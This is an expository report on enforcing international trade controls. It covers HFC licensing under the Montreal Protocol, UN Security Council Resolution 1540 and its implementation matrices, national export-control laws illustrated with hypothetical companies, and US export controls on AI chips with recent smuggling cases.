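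The fund will have less money in the next three years than in 2024–2026, when it had a record $965 million, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). The parties' technical and economic panel estimated needs of $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion for 2027–2029, according to another allAfrica article. At their meeting in Kigali in November 2026, the parties agreed on $695 million, of which only $360 million is new money. The Ozone Secretariat describes this as adequate, but it is a little over half of the panel's lower estimate and has to cover the last phase-outs of ozone-depleting refrigerants as well as the HFC cuts.

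If a country misses a cap or fails to report, the case goes to the Implementation Committee, which has ten member countries, two from each of five regions. The committee asks the government for an explanation and usually for a plan with dates. It can recommend help, a formal caution or the suspension of treaty rights, but the full meeting of the parties decides.

Even this committee depends on diplomatic agreement. In November 2025 the parties could not agree on its members for 2026. Czechia had nominated itself for an Eastern European seat, but opponents accused it of trying to exclude five Central Asian countries from that regional group, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the Thirty-Seventh Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2025). According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026), the parties resolved the matter at an extraordinary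 meeting that July. In the meantime, the committee could have met with the five members who were halfway through their terms.

### American, Chinese and Australian laws

The United States divided its cap into tradable quotas called allowances. In 1988 the EPA gave them to CFC producers and importers in proportion to their 1986 production and imports, and in 1990 Congress wrote an allowance system into the Clean Air Act. A producer needed both a production and a consumption allowance for each kilogram of CFCs it made, and could recover the consumption allowance by proving that it had exported the chemical. A company that sold allowances also had to give up a small extra amount, so each trade lowered the national total. The EPA treats each kilogram beyond a company's allowances as a separate violation.

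Free allowances were valuable because the shrinking supply pushed up prices. Congress took back some of this windfall with an excise tax, which it put in the tax code rather than the Clean Air Act. The tax on a pound of CFC-12 rose from $1.37 in 1990 to $5.35 in 1995. It encouraged buyers to switch to substitutes, but it also made smuggling more profitable, since a dealer who evaded the tax in 1995 saved about $160 on a standard 30-pound cylinder. The tax also allowed prosecutors to charge smugglers with tax fraud. The Environmental Investigation Agency mentions a 1996 case over a $22 million scheme involving CFC-12, then the largest of its kind.

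The EPA's attempt to restrict HFCs revealed a gap in the Clean Air Act. In 2017 the D.C. Circuit, which had also decided the methyl bromide case, held that the agency could not use the act's rules on substitutes to make companies give up HFCs they had already adopted. Congress had written those rules to replace ozone-depleting substances, and HFCs do not deplete ozone.

Congress passed the American Innovation and Manufacturing (AIM) Act in December 2020, almost two years before the United States ratified the Kigali Amendment. The act requires the same cuts in hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) as the amendment does for most developed countries, reaching 85 per cent in 2036, and the Environmental Protection Agency issued the first allowances for 2022. American companies therefore had a duty to cut HFCs before their country had one under the treaty. Because the companies' duty comes from the statute,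 it would have remained in force if the Senate had rejected the amendment.

In 2023 the D.C. Circuit struck down two EPA measures because the AIM Act did not authorise them. One banned disposable cylinders, which smugglers often use, and the other required companies to put a scannable code on each container. The EU, Canada, Australia, Türkiye and India already ban disposable cylinders, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency. In 2025 the same court rejected a claim that the act was unconstitutional because it gave the EPA too little guidance on how to divide the allowances. The first conviction involving charges related to the act was of a smuggler who hid refrigerants in vehicles, brought them across the border and offered them for sale online.

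China relies more on direct permission from the state. A 2010 State Council regulation requires production quotas, and it has also covered HFCs since March 2024. The environment ministry publishes each producer's quota and a smaller limit on what the company may sell in China. Production above that limit can only be exported. The HFC production quotas for 2024 totalled about 1.85 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent.

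Separate Chinese measures, first issued in 2014 and revised in 2025, govern imports and exports. Under the 2014 version, a trader needed a yearly quota, then the environmental authorities' approval for each shipment, and finally a licence from the commerce authorities to show to customs. Each approval expired after 90 days. The process was slow for traders, but it made it difficult to use one document for two cargoes.

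Australia passed its ozone protection act in 1989 and later extended it to synthetic greenhouse gases. The country no longer makes any of these refrigerants, so it mainly regulates imports and exports. A company needs a licence to import or export the gases in bulk, and importers of HFCs also need a quota. The HFC quotas began in January 2018, a year before the Kigali Amendment took effect.

Australian law also requires a licence to import equipment that contains refrigerant, such as air conditioners and cars. The protocol's consumption formula excludes this refrigerant because it counts only bulk substances. Importers pay a levy that helps fund the programme, and technicians who handle refrigerants need a licence. At the 2025 meeting in Nairobi, officials identified licensing equipment and charging fees as good practice.

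The American system gives companies the most freedom to trade quotas, which helps the cheapest cuts happen first, but it depends on the EPA being able to track quotas between owners. China approves each shipment separately, which takes more officials but leaves less to sort out afterwards. Australia has an easier task than either because it has no producers to supervise and its refrigerants arrive by sea or air. A poorer country with long land borders and a two-person ozone unit could copy the Australian act exactly and still get worse results.

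### Licensing systems on paper and in practice

By November 2025, 162 of the 169 parties to the Kigali Amendment had reported a licensing system for HFCs, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/10*. In the decision, the parties criticised only Djibouti and San Marino for failing to report. The other five had probably joined too recently to have missed their deadline. The parties invited San Marino, which had accepted the amendment in 2020, to send a representative to the Implementation Committee unless it reported first.

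San Marino has about 34,000 inhabitants, so its refrigerant imports can hardly affect the world total. The quality of the other 162 systems matters far more, and the parties had asked about it a year earlier. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVI/9*, adopted in 2024, told the secretariat to update its summary of the features that licensing systems have in common. The resulting review covered 100 systems. The Environmental Investigation Agency took these figures from it:

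| Feature | Systems out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Mention mandatory reporting | 79 |
| Explicitly require a licence for exports | 70 |
| Issue a licence for each shipment | 29 |
| Are fully electronic and linked to customs clearance | 25 |
| Cover goods in transit | About 25 |

The figure on exports is the most serious, because Article 4B requires export licences and the formula for consumption subtracts exports. An authority that does not license exports has no permit to check against Ashby's claim that 60 tonnes left the country. The review counted explicit mentions, so some of the other 30 systems may license exports in practice under broader wording, but the rest lack the export controls that the Article requires.

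Most of the remaining figures concern how easily a trader could cheat. Without a separate licence for each shipment, Crane might show the same yearly document at two ports. If customs officers had no electronic link to the licensing office, they might not notice that Crane had used up its quota. And if the law does not oblige Crane to report what it actually imported, the national authority may have to guess the import figure, one of the three numbers in the formula.

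In 2007 the parties recommended measures that governments "may consider", among them shipment permits, quotas and the monitoring of transit. The list followed a study of licensing in 20 countries, which found that the systems varied widely and that hardly anyone had assessed whether they worked. The agency concludes that the parties have not carried out these recommendations, which is a fair description of practice. But because the measures were optional, a country that ignores transit leaves open one of smugglers' oldest routes without necessarily being in breach.

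The agency's more important criticism is that a party has to report only that it has set up a licensing system, and nobody has to confirm that the system meets the treaty's requirements. The Multilateral Fund fills some of this gap. Before paying for phase-outs of HCFCs, an intermediate generation of refrigerants, it has required governments to confirm that they have an enforceable licensing and quota system. It has also required independent checks of consumption figures in its larger recipient countries. Rich countries don't receive money from the fund, so it can't impose these conditions on them.

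Governments may also hesitate to reveal problems. Officials at the 2025 meeting discussed why countries report so few cases of illegal trade to the secretariat. One reason they gave was a fear that a seizure would make the licensing system look weak, although it could equally show that customs officers were doing their job. Countries that search hardest for smuggled gas may therefore look worse than countries that don't search. Other reasons were poor computer systems, delays in passing legislation, mislabelled cargoes and weak coordination between ministries.

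Licensing can also become hard to enforce once the gas has crossed the border. HFC quotas have traditionally applied to imports, and a repair shop usually can't tell whether a cylinder came in under one. A 2019 survey of car repair shops by the German state of Hesse, cited by the Environmental Investigation Agency, found that about a quarter of the most common car refrigerant was illegal and that 68 per cent of respondents didn't know whether a quota covered their gas. Customs officers also find HFCs harder to identify than the older refrigerants. Developing countries reported consuming eight HCFCs in 2013 and 58 HFCs and blends in 2023.

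The Ozone Secretariat's *Draft decisions for consideration by the Thirty-Eighth Meeting of the Parties* (2026) contains two proposals for improving licensing, which were put before the parties in Kigali in November 2026. The African countries asked for a checklist of what an effective licensing system contains, standard procedures for handling illegal trade, and a study of free licensing software that customs offices could use. They also wanted the Multilateral Fund to assess what further training developing countries needed.

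Australia, Canada, the EU, Norway and Switzerland put more emphasis on what governments should do and disclose. Under their draft, countries would have been asked to track trade in free trade zones and report where their imports came from, so that the secretariat could compare one country's exports with another's imports. Governments would also have been encouraged to cover transit and check companies' figures against customs data. The draft included a request for a list of core features, but only "for information purposes".

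The two proposals overlapped a good deal, and neither would have let anyone inspect a national licensing system or reject an inadequate one. After the preparatory talks in July, the Earth Negotiations Bulletin described the difficulty as how to strengthen licensing and enforcement without placing extra burdens on developing countries. In Kigali the parties could not agree even on additional voluntary tools and postponed the matter to 2027.

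## Resolution 1540 and the duty of every state to legislate

The UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540 on 28 April 2004. The resolution orders every state to pass laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state actors, whatever treaties the state has joined. It applied to India, Israel and Pakistan, for example, which had never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Montreal Protocol, by contrast, could oblige a government to license refrigerants only after that government had joined.

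The resolution defines a non-state actor as an individual or entity not acting under the lawful authority of any state, so the term covers ordinary companies as well as terrorist groups. Olberg (2006) explains in *Implementing Resolution 1540* that the United States initiated the resolution partly because of the discovery of a nuclear black market run by the Pakistani scientist A.Q. Khan. One of Khan's suppliers was a factory in Malaysia that made centrifuge parts for Libya and said it didn't know what they were for. Malaysia had no general export-control statute until 2010.

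### What the resolution implies for companies

Paragraph 1 bars governments from giving any support to non-state actors who try to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or the missiles and drones that deliver them. It places no duty on private companies, but paragraphs 2 and 3 require each state to regulate them.

| Paragraph | What the state must have | What a company might then have to do |
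|---|---|---|
| 2 | Laws that prohibit making, acquiring, possessing, developing, moving or using the weapons, and attempting, assisting or financing any of this | Refuse to make a weapon or to help a customer who wants one |
| 3(a) | Measures to account for and secure sensitive items in production, use, storage and transport | Keep an inventory of a toxin and report any loss |
| 3(b) | Physical protection | Guard the building and restrict who enters the store |
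| 3(c) | Border controls and policing against trafficking and brokering | Describe cargo truthfully and open it for customs |
| 3(d) | Controls on exports, transit, related finance and transport, and end users, with penalties | Obtain an export licence and check who will use the goods |

The last column gives typical examples, since the resolution leaves the details to national law. It doesn't explicitly require criminal penalties for violating the bans in paragraph 2. According to the 1540 Committee's *Summary record of the 69th meeting* (2016), Russia objected to a proposal to require them because this would expand states' obligations. In practice, it is hard to see how a ban on private nerve agents could be effective without criminal penalties.

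Two provisions that matter a good deal to companies are only requests, in which the Council "calls upon" states to develop control lists when necessary and to inform industry of its obligations. Olberg examined 48 of the first national reports and found that 90 per cent referred to the bans and the export controls, but only 63 per cent mentioned informing industry and the public.

The export controls were the largest addition to existing rules. Masahiko Asada, a professor of international law, notes in APLN's *Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004)* that the older export-control groups had only about forty members each and issued non-binding guidelines. The resolution made export controls a legal duty for all UN members. It also covered goods passing through a country, and the finance and transport behind a sale.

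### Whether the Council may legislate

Governments usually make international law by negotiating treaties that each of them can decline to join. To defend the resolution, its supporters need four propositions:

1. Every UN member has agreed to carry out the Security Council's decisions.
2. Chapter VII of the UN Charter lets the Council take binding measures once it finds a threat to international peace.
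3. The spread of these weapons is such a threat in general, even when nobody can name the next buyer.
4. An order to pass national laws is one of the measures that the Council may take.

The first proposition comes from Article 25 of the Charter. The article does not distinguish between responding to crises and writing general rules, although critics can argue that in 1945 states agreed only to a body that would do the former. The second proposition is also in the Charter's text, and the Council was careful to satisfy it. A Chatham House briefing paper explains that the Council declared proliferation a threat to peace, as it had in 1992, and could therefore lay down binding rules.

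The third proposition is more open to dispute. Most earlier measures under Chapter VII dealt with a particular war or government, and if a threat needs no place or date, the Council could justify permanent rules on almost anything dangerous. Supporters can point to Khan, whose customers had their equipment before the Council could have named a specific crisis. The Charter also lets the Council decide what counts as a threat.

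Article 41 of the UN Charter lists measures the Security Council can order, such as cutting off trade and diplomatic relations, but does not mention legislation. In 1995, however, the appeals chamber of the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that the listed measures were only examples. The Council had also issued a similar order before Resolution 1540. In 2001, Resolution 1373 required all states to make financing terrorism a crime. A single precedent is weak support for such a broad power, but few governments have since acted as though the orders were invalid.

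During the negotiations, states also objected to how the Council was using its power. Olberg recounts that the permanent members spent about six months on the draft before officially giving it to the ten elected members on 24 March 2004. More than a third of all UN members made statements at an open meeting on 22 April, six days before the vote. One country complained that it had fought for the chance to speak and that the drafters then ignored it. Non-nuclear states objected that the text contained almost nothing about disarmament. They obtained a reference to it in the preamble, which creates no duty.

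Some critics accepted that the problem was urgent but wanted the duties to expire and a negotiated treaty to replace them. Treaties are slow. In July 2005 governments agreed to strengthen the convention on the physical protection of nuclear material, but the changes took effect only in 2016. Urgency is a reason to act before a treaty is ready, but it doesn't explain why the Council's rules should be permanent. The Council also weakened its argument from urgency by setting no deadline for states to pass the laws.

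The final text made concessions to national sovereignty. States legislate "in accordance with their national procedures", and paragraph 5 protects their rights and duties under the existing weapons treaties. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, found that the final version addressed many of the concerns but that some distrust remained, possibly because of the process. Participants at a 2009 review meeting heard that states now viewed the resolution as "coming together for common cause", according to the United Nations' *What Was Once Seen as Security Council Interference in Domestic Affairs*.

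Governments may have found the resolution easier to accept because the Council did little to enforce it. The Council has not imposed sanctions on any state merely for lacking the required laws. Like a treaty, the resolution needs a national law before it binds companies.

### How the Committee fills in its matrix

The 1540 Committee, made up of all fifteen Council members, monitors the resolution. Since 2005 it has kept a standard table, called a matrix, for each UN member. According to the Committee's *1540 Matrices*, a small group of experts fills in the table, mostly from the government's own reports, and adds other official information. The government may comment, and once it agrees with the contents, the Committee approves the matrix and publishes it with the government's consent.

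The 2016 review counted 64,076 possible measures for 193 states, or 332 for each. One field might concern whether national law forbids private persons to possess biological weapons. The experts can leave a field blank or enter one of three marks:

- An "X" means that the Committee considers that the state has taken the required steps, or that the state has cited specific evidence of them.
- A question mark means that the law or other measure cited may be incomplete or not directly relevant.
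- "NA" means that the field doesn't apply, because the state has specified in a legally binding instrument that it has no such materials or facilities.
- A blank means that there is too little information for an "X" or a question mark.

The Committee warns that an "X" doesn't prove that a state has fully met its obligation, and that the matrix is not a tool for measuring compliance. Corvia, the imaginary country with a complete solvent law that nobody applied, could get an "X" for nearly every provision in it. Brome's faulty definition of a producer might also get one, unless an expert knew the trade well enough to notice the problem. A blank may mean that the country has no law or that it has one but hasn't told the Committee about it.

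### What the reviews counted

The Council asked for first reports by 28 October 2004, and 51 states met that deadline. In the 48 reports that Olberg examined, governments listed 27 measures they had taken since the resolution and 50 they planned. Eighteen of the 48 reports mentioned no new measures. Yemen sent five lines saying that it had no weapons of mass destruction, without saying what its law forbade private persons to do. Olberg did not treat the low numbers as non-compliance, because few parliaments can pass such laws in six months.

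The number of recorded measures rose quickly around the 1540 Committee's first comprehensive review in 2009. The Committee's *Report of the Committee established pursuant to Security Council resolution 1540 (2004)* (2011) finds that 32 states reported a legal framework on the manufacture and production of nuclear materials in 2006, 71 in 2009 and more than 120 in 2011. The average state had measures in 93 matrix fields in 2008 and 128 in 2011. Some of this growth may reflect better records rather than new laws, since the experts had begun to prepare matrices for states that had never reported.

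At the second review, in 2016, the matrices recorded 48 per cent of all possible measures, about seven percentage points more than in 2011, according to the 1540 Committee's *Report of the Security Council Committee established pursuant to resolution 1540 (2004)* (2016). The share was 51 per cent for nuclear weapons, 50 for chemical and 42 for biological. It varied far more by region, from 85 per cent in Western European and other states and 80 in Eastern Europe to 41 in Asia-Pacific, 39 in Latin America and the Caribbean and 28 in Africa.

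A background paper by the 1540 Committee (2016) counts how many states had each type of trade control in 2011 and 2016:

| States with | Nuclear | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|---|
| Border controls | 163 → 178 | 166 → 179 | 167 → 176 |
| Export-control legislation | 116 → 137 | 124 → 130 | 113 → 103 |
| A control list | 79 → 94 | 85 → 108 | 72 → 77 |

Nearly every state had some form of border control, probably because they already had customs services to collect duties. Fewer had export-control laws, and fewer still had a list of the goods that need a licence. At least 43 states had a nuclear export law but no recorded nuclear control list, so an exporter there might have had to guess whether a particular valve needed a licence.

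The paper calls the overall trend a steady increase, although the number of states with biological export laws fell by ten. Ten parliaments are unlikely to have repealed such laws within five years. The drop may instead reflect the Committee's 2013 revision of its matrix template, or a stricter reading of the same laws by the experts. Either would make comparisons between years less reliable, including those that show progress.

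States had adopted bans more often than controls. By 2016, 161 states had a legal framework prohibiting non-state actors from manufacturing chemical weapons, up from 135 in 2011, and 116 specifically prohibited them from possessing biological weapons. Rules for securing chemicals in factories and during transport had hardly improved. In the nuclear field, most new control measures were legal texts, and enforcement had progressed more slowly.

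The third review ended in 2022. That November the Council extended the Committee's mandate for ten years, according to WorldECR's *Resolution 1540 renewal ‘shows Security Council flexibility’* (2022), and asked for another comprehensive review by December 2027. Preparations for that review have so far produced mostly counts of documents. Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026), a briefing by an independent research organisation, puts the number of states that have submitted a first report at 185, up from 176 in 2016.

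*1540er Issue #4* (2026), published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), says that work on updating the matrices has begun and that governments had until the end of May 2026 to send new information. It also says that six of the eleven members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations have export-control legislation, 22 years after the resolution required it of all of them. Governments rarely volunteer new information. In one recent annual reporting period, the 1540 Committee received additional information from only two states.

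### Why implementation is uneven

Resolution 1540 sets no deadline, which makes it difficult to say when a delay became a breach. The Montreal Protocol, by contrast, gave governments a date for their trade licensing systems, and the Ozone Secretariat could name those that missed it. Asada argues that without a deadline no state is technically in breach of the resolution, however long it waits. That goes too far, because a government that has done nothing for two decades can hardly claim to be carrying out the Council's decision in good faith.

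The Council could still add a deadline. In the 2016 consultations, Russia opposed a list of basic measures that all states must take within a set period, calling the idea "nothing but coercion". It also opposed blacklists and argued that new requirements were premature while most countries had not met the existing ones.

The resolution's vague wording does more than its missing deadline to explain why biological controls lag behind chemical ones. Neither has a deadline, so the lack of one may explain why the totals are low but cannot explain the difference. The resolution calls for "appropriate" and "effective" laws without defining either word, and Asada reports the view that many developing countries with little experience of export controls would have no idea what to enact. Its definition of related materials refers to items in treaties and arrangements or "included on national control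 lists", which is little help to a country writing its first list.

Other treaties make up for this vagueness in some fields. The Chemical Weapons Convention specifies what its members must prohibit and has an organisation that reminds them, and most states have agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency on nuclear material. The Biological Weapons Convention has no comparable organisation and imposes fewer detailed duties. The chemical figures fit this explanation well, because the bans the convention requires spread quickly, while the security measures it barely covers did not.

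Asada suggests that a new resolution could make the export-control groups' lists binding on all states, since the Council had already reproduced them in UN documents for its sanctions on North Korea. The Committee has instead published its first technical guide to export controls, which governments need not follow.

Lack of capacity probably explains much of the regional difference. Of the 17 states that had sent no report by April 2016, 13 were African, and most African requests for help covered the whole resolution rather than a specific problem. Africa's share of recorded measures rose by ten percentage points between 2011 and 2016, while the Committee was working closely with the African Union. Eastern Europe's share rose by just as much, though, and many governments there had European Union rules to apply or copy.

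The Committee has no equivalent of the Multilateral Fund and mainly passes requests for help, including help with drafting laws, to governments and organisations that might provide it. It received 14 requests between the 2009 and 2016 reviews and recorded 45 positive responses, but a positive response does not guarantee that help was delivered. The Committee also had no chair and only six of its nine experts in March 2026, according to Security Council Report. The United States wanted to give the experts more freedom, while Russia insisted that they work under the Committee's strict direction.

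Some countries also have little to control. The 1540 Committee notes that one region has more than 600 nuclear facilities and another has four, and that states which use more nuclear energy have more of the nuclear measures in place. A low score may therefore reflect a small industry, especially since a state without nuclear facilities is marked "NA" only if it has stated in a binding instrument that it has none, and is otherwise left blank.

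Having no nuclear, chemical or biological materials is mainly an excuse for not having rules on accounting for and guarding them. Any country can still ban private possession of these weapons, and any country with a port can check the goods that pass through it. A. Q. Khan's network shipped centrifuge parts through Dubai, although the United Arab Emirates had no nuclear reactor at the time.

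## Export-control laws

Resolution 1540 requires every state to control exports of weapons-related goods, but it does not list the goods. Most national control lists draw on lists written by four informal groups of supplier countries. None of the groups is based on a treaty, so exporters have to follow their lists only where national law requires it.

### From an informal list to a binding one

Supplier countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group after India tested a nuclear device in 1974 made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had provided for peaceful purposes. The Australia Group, which covers chemical and biological weapons, dates from 1985, when Iraq was making chemical weapons partly from Western ingredients. The Missile Technology Control Regime followed in 1987 and covers missiles and drones. The Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996 replaced a Cold War embargo committee and covers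 conventional arms and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses.

Many countries belong to all four export-control groups. The members of each group agree on a list by consensus and promise one another to apply it in their own countries. There is no treaty for a parliament to ratify or a court to apply, even in the Netherlands, where courts may apply published treaties directly.

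An exporter's duty begins when its government copies an export-control group's list into national law. The United States has a Commerce Control List, for example, and EU countries share one list under an EU regulation. A country can control goods without belonging to the group that listed them. China belongs only to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, but its national list also includes many of the chemicals and missile parts that other groups control.

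Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement can also control more than the group's list covers. Changes to that list need the consent of every member, including Russia. In September 2024 the United States added quantum computers and some chipmaking equipment to its own list without waiting for the group, and made it easier to export them to countries that adopted equivalent controls.

### One machine tool, from order to licence

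Suppose Falk, a company in a country with a complete export-control law, makes a five-axis milling machine that can cut complicated shapes, including both pump impellers and parts for missiles. Gresham, a pump manufacturer abroad, orders one for $400,000.

Falk first classifies the machine by comparing its specifications with the national control list. The classification depends on details such as how many axes can move at once and whether the machine can return to the same position to within about a thousandth of a millimetre. Exporters usually classify their own goods, so the national authority relies on their honesty. In the early 1980s, the Japanese company Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union milling machines suitable for making submarine propellers, after describing them to the Japanese authorities as a simpler model.

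If the machine is on the list, Falk looks up the destination. If it is a close ally, a general licence may let Falk ship the machine without applying for an individual one. For most other countries, Falk needs an individual licence, and officials examine the end user, Gresham. Gresham signs a statement that it will use the machine to make pumps and won't resell it without permission. The officials check Gresham's name against blacklists, consult the intelligence services and may send embassy staff to see whether the factory exists. They may also ask why a pump maker needs such a precise machine. They can refuse the licence or attach conditions, such as a later inspection.

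Falk may need a licence even if the machine falls just short of the listed precision. Under a catch-all rule, an exporter must apply for one if it knows, or the authority tells it, that unlisted goods are meant for a weapons programme. Without this rule, a buyer could avoid the licence requirement by ordering a machine just below the threshold. But prosecutors find it harder to prove that an exporter knew about the intended use than to prove that a machine meets the listed precision.

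After delivery, Gresham may ask Falk to email software or technical drawings, which can also need a licence even though customs officers never see them. American law also treats showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export. Both American and EU rules require Falk to keep its records of the sale for five years so that inspectors can reconstruct it later. If Falk has broken the law, it may be fined or lose the right to export, and its managers may go to prison.

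Suppose Gresham is a front company and the machine travels through Arden, the country in the earlier example that never passed its solvent law. Arden has no transit controls either. In Arden's free port, Gresham's agent can give the container new papers and load it onto a ship to a country for which Falk's government would have refused a licence, without breaking any of Arden's laws. Customs officers from Falk's country cannot open a container in Arden. Arden's officers could, but they have no legal reason to stop a machine that Arden does not control and nobody is importing. Falk's government may learn of the diversion only when embassy staff visit Gresham and find no machine.

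Gresham could also have avoided the licensing office altogether by inventing a customer in a country for which the machine needed no licence.

### Applying national law abroad

Falk's government could make it a crime under its own law to divert the machine, even in Arden. Few governments had such laws when Gibson and Shirazyan wrote *The UN Security Council Resolution 1540* (2012), a report for the Nautilus Institute. Of 179 states, only 51 had reported applying any of their relevant laws abroad, 50 for chemical weapons, 44 for biological and 43 for nuclear. The chemical figure is probably highest because the Chemical Weapons Convention requires its members to punish their own nationals for violations committed anywhere. Even so, 50 is a low number, since nearly every country had joined the convention by then.

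Gibson and Shirazyan examined 36 of these states more closely and found that all of them relied on nationality. Under Swiss law, for instance, a Swiss citizen or resident who brokers nuclear weapons abroad faces up to ten years in prison. A similar law in Falk's country would apply to Gresham's agent only if he were a citizen or resident there. The figures come from the 1540 Committee's matrices of late 2010, which did not yet include China, Malaysia or Indonesia. They do not cover prosecutions.

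The United States takes a broader approach and continues to control goods after they leave the country. If Falk were American, its machine would still be subject to American controls in Arden, and Gresham's agent might need an American licence to send it on, whatever his nationality. China has adopted parts of this approach.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Main statute | Export Control Reform Act (2018) | Export Control Law (2020) |
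| Scope | Dual-use goods, software and technology, and some military items; another statute covers most weapons | Dual-use, military and nuclear goods, technology and services |
| Reach abroad | Re-exports, and foreign goods with enough controlled American content or made with certain American technology | Re-exports, and foreigners whose violations endanger China's security; since December 2024 the commerce ministry can extend controls to foreign goods with Chinese content or technology |
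| Penalties | Up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million criminal fine per violation; civil fines of up to twice the value of the sale, or about $375,000 if that is more | Fines of five to ten times the value of an unlicensed sale, or 500,000 to 5 million yuan for small sales; prison under the criminal code |

The American civil fine for illegally selling Falk's $400,000 machine could reach $800,000, while the Chinese fine would be between $2 million and $4 million. American prosecutors could also seek prison sentences and a criminal fine. For a foreign company, though, the greater threat may be losing access to American products. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers the controls, can put a company on its Entity List, after which suppliers need a licence to sell it American goods. This threat works best on companies that cannot easily buy elsewhere,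 and few countries have enough important suppliers to make it.

### Measuring the differences

In the most detailed public comparison of national systems, Albright, Burkhard and colleagues (2024), in *The Peddling Peril Index (PPI) 2023/2024*, scored 200 countries and territories on 104 indicators. They work at the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington. A country can earn up to 1,300 points in five areas, which the index weights very differently:

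| Area | Points available | Average share achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Legislation | 200 | 63% |
| International commitments | 100 | 58% |
| Ability to monitor and detect trade | 200 | 54% |
| Enforcement | 400 | 42% |
| Preventing the financing of weapons programmes | 400 | 30% |

The average score was 579, up from 546 in 2021. France came first with 1,083 points, just ahead of the United States with 1,075. Of the 200, 121 earned less than half of the points. Countries did better on legislation than on enforcement, and many resemble Corvia, the imaginary country with a complete law that nobody applied.

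The institute counted only 76 countries with a comprehensive export-control law, meaning one that covered both nuclear goods and nuclear-related dual-use goods. Morocco was the only country added since 2021. The 1540 Committee's much higher count for 2016 probably included narrower laws.

The index has several weaknesses. Staff relied on public sources and some interviews with experts, and did not visit countries or send questionnaires to governments. They used the 1540 matrices, but checked the entries on legislation against the laws where they could. Some points depend on expert judgement, and different weights would change the ranking. The indicators also deal mainly with nuclear trade, so a high score is weak evidence of good controls on other goods. Albright and colleagues caution that a high score does not mean a country's controls are adequate.

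American and European assistance programmes help governments write export-control laws where they have none. Paile-Calvo and the State Department's Office of Export Control Cooperation report in *Domestic Controls* (2024) that the European programme has helped 53 countries and that Qatar passed a law in 2024. In Vietnam, the two programmes had by then held seven workshops on a draft law that had not yet passed. This is the programmes' own account, though the lack of a law in Vietnam does not flatter them.

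### AI chips without a treaty

In October 2022 the United States began restricting exports to China of advanced chips for training and running AI models. No treaty or supplier group required this. The United States could act largely alone because Nvidia, the leading designer, is American, and the factories in Taiwan that make its chips depend on American technology.

Companies soon found ways around the first rules. Nvidia designed chips for China with slower connections between them, which kept them below the limit. In October 2023 BIS replaced the test of connection speed with one based on performance density, and extended licensing to 43 countries to catch chips on their way to China, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). Nvidia responded with another chip, the H20. The United States required a licence for the H20 in April 2025 but lifted the restriction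 in July. In January 2026 it began reviewing sales of the more powerful H200 to China case by case instead of presuming refusal.

Until late 2026 Chinese companies could also rent chips in foreign data centres without importing them, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The limit is the computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad if a data centre starts renting them to such customers, according to National Law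 Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

The rule addresses the weak point of a catch-all control, which is the need to prove knowledge. A supplier must obtain information about how the data centre checks its customers and who owns them. If the data centre won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of the prohibited use. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence unless the recipient has its headquarters in the United States and reports monthly.

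The same rule removed a specific control on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). That control was part of a broader January 2025 rule that BIS never enforced. American law therefore covers chips much more thoroughly than the models companies train on them.

Smugglers have nevertheless moved large numbers of chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that China had received smuggled chips equivalent to about 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, roughly a third of its total computing power. The 90 per cent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. The figure combines an estimate based on alleged diversions outside China with another based on the market for smuggled chips inside it. Their medians, 530,000 and 700,000 respectively, are reassuringly close, although some of the same chips may appear in both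 sets of evidence.

The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Publicly reported allegations add up to nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents, but courts have not tested most of them, and some of those chips may never have reached China. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, had earlier found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which also suggested a sizeable market.

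Some of the alleged schemes closely resemble the diversion of Falk's machine. In October 2026 American authorities arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a California computer company, on charges of smuggling servers worth more than $300 million to China. According to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), he used false paperwork and shipped through third countries. Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* names these countries as Malaysia and Singapore. He allegedly shipped there in 2023 and 2024, when such exports did not need a licence. Lui has not been convicted.

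In a larger case, prosecutors in March 2026 charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro, but not the company itself, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion in technology. One of them, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, has pleaded guilty, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The indictment alleges that he helped set up dummy servers and lied to a Commerce Department officer who had come to inspect the real ones, which were already in China or on their way there.

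BIS can also be slow to act. The government began investigating Megaspeed, a data centre operator in Singapore, in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. BIS did not add the company to the Entity List until November 2026, according to CBS News' *Trump administration adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist after Jensen Huang scandal*. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

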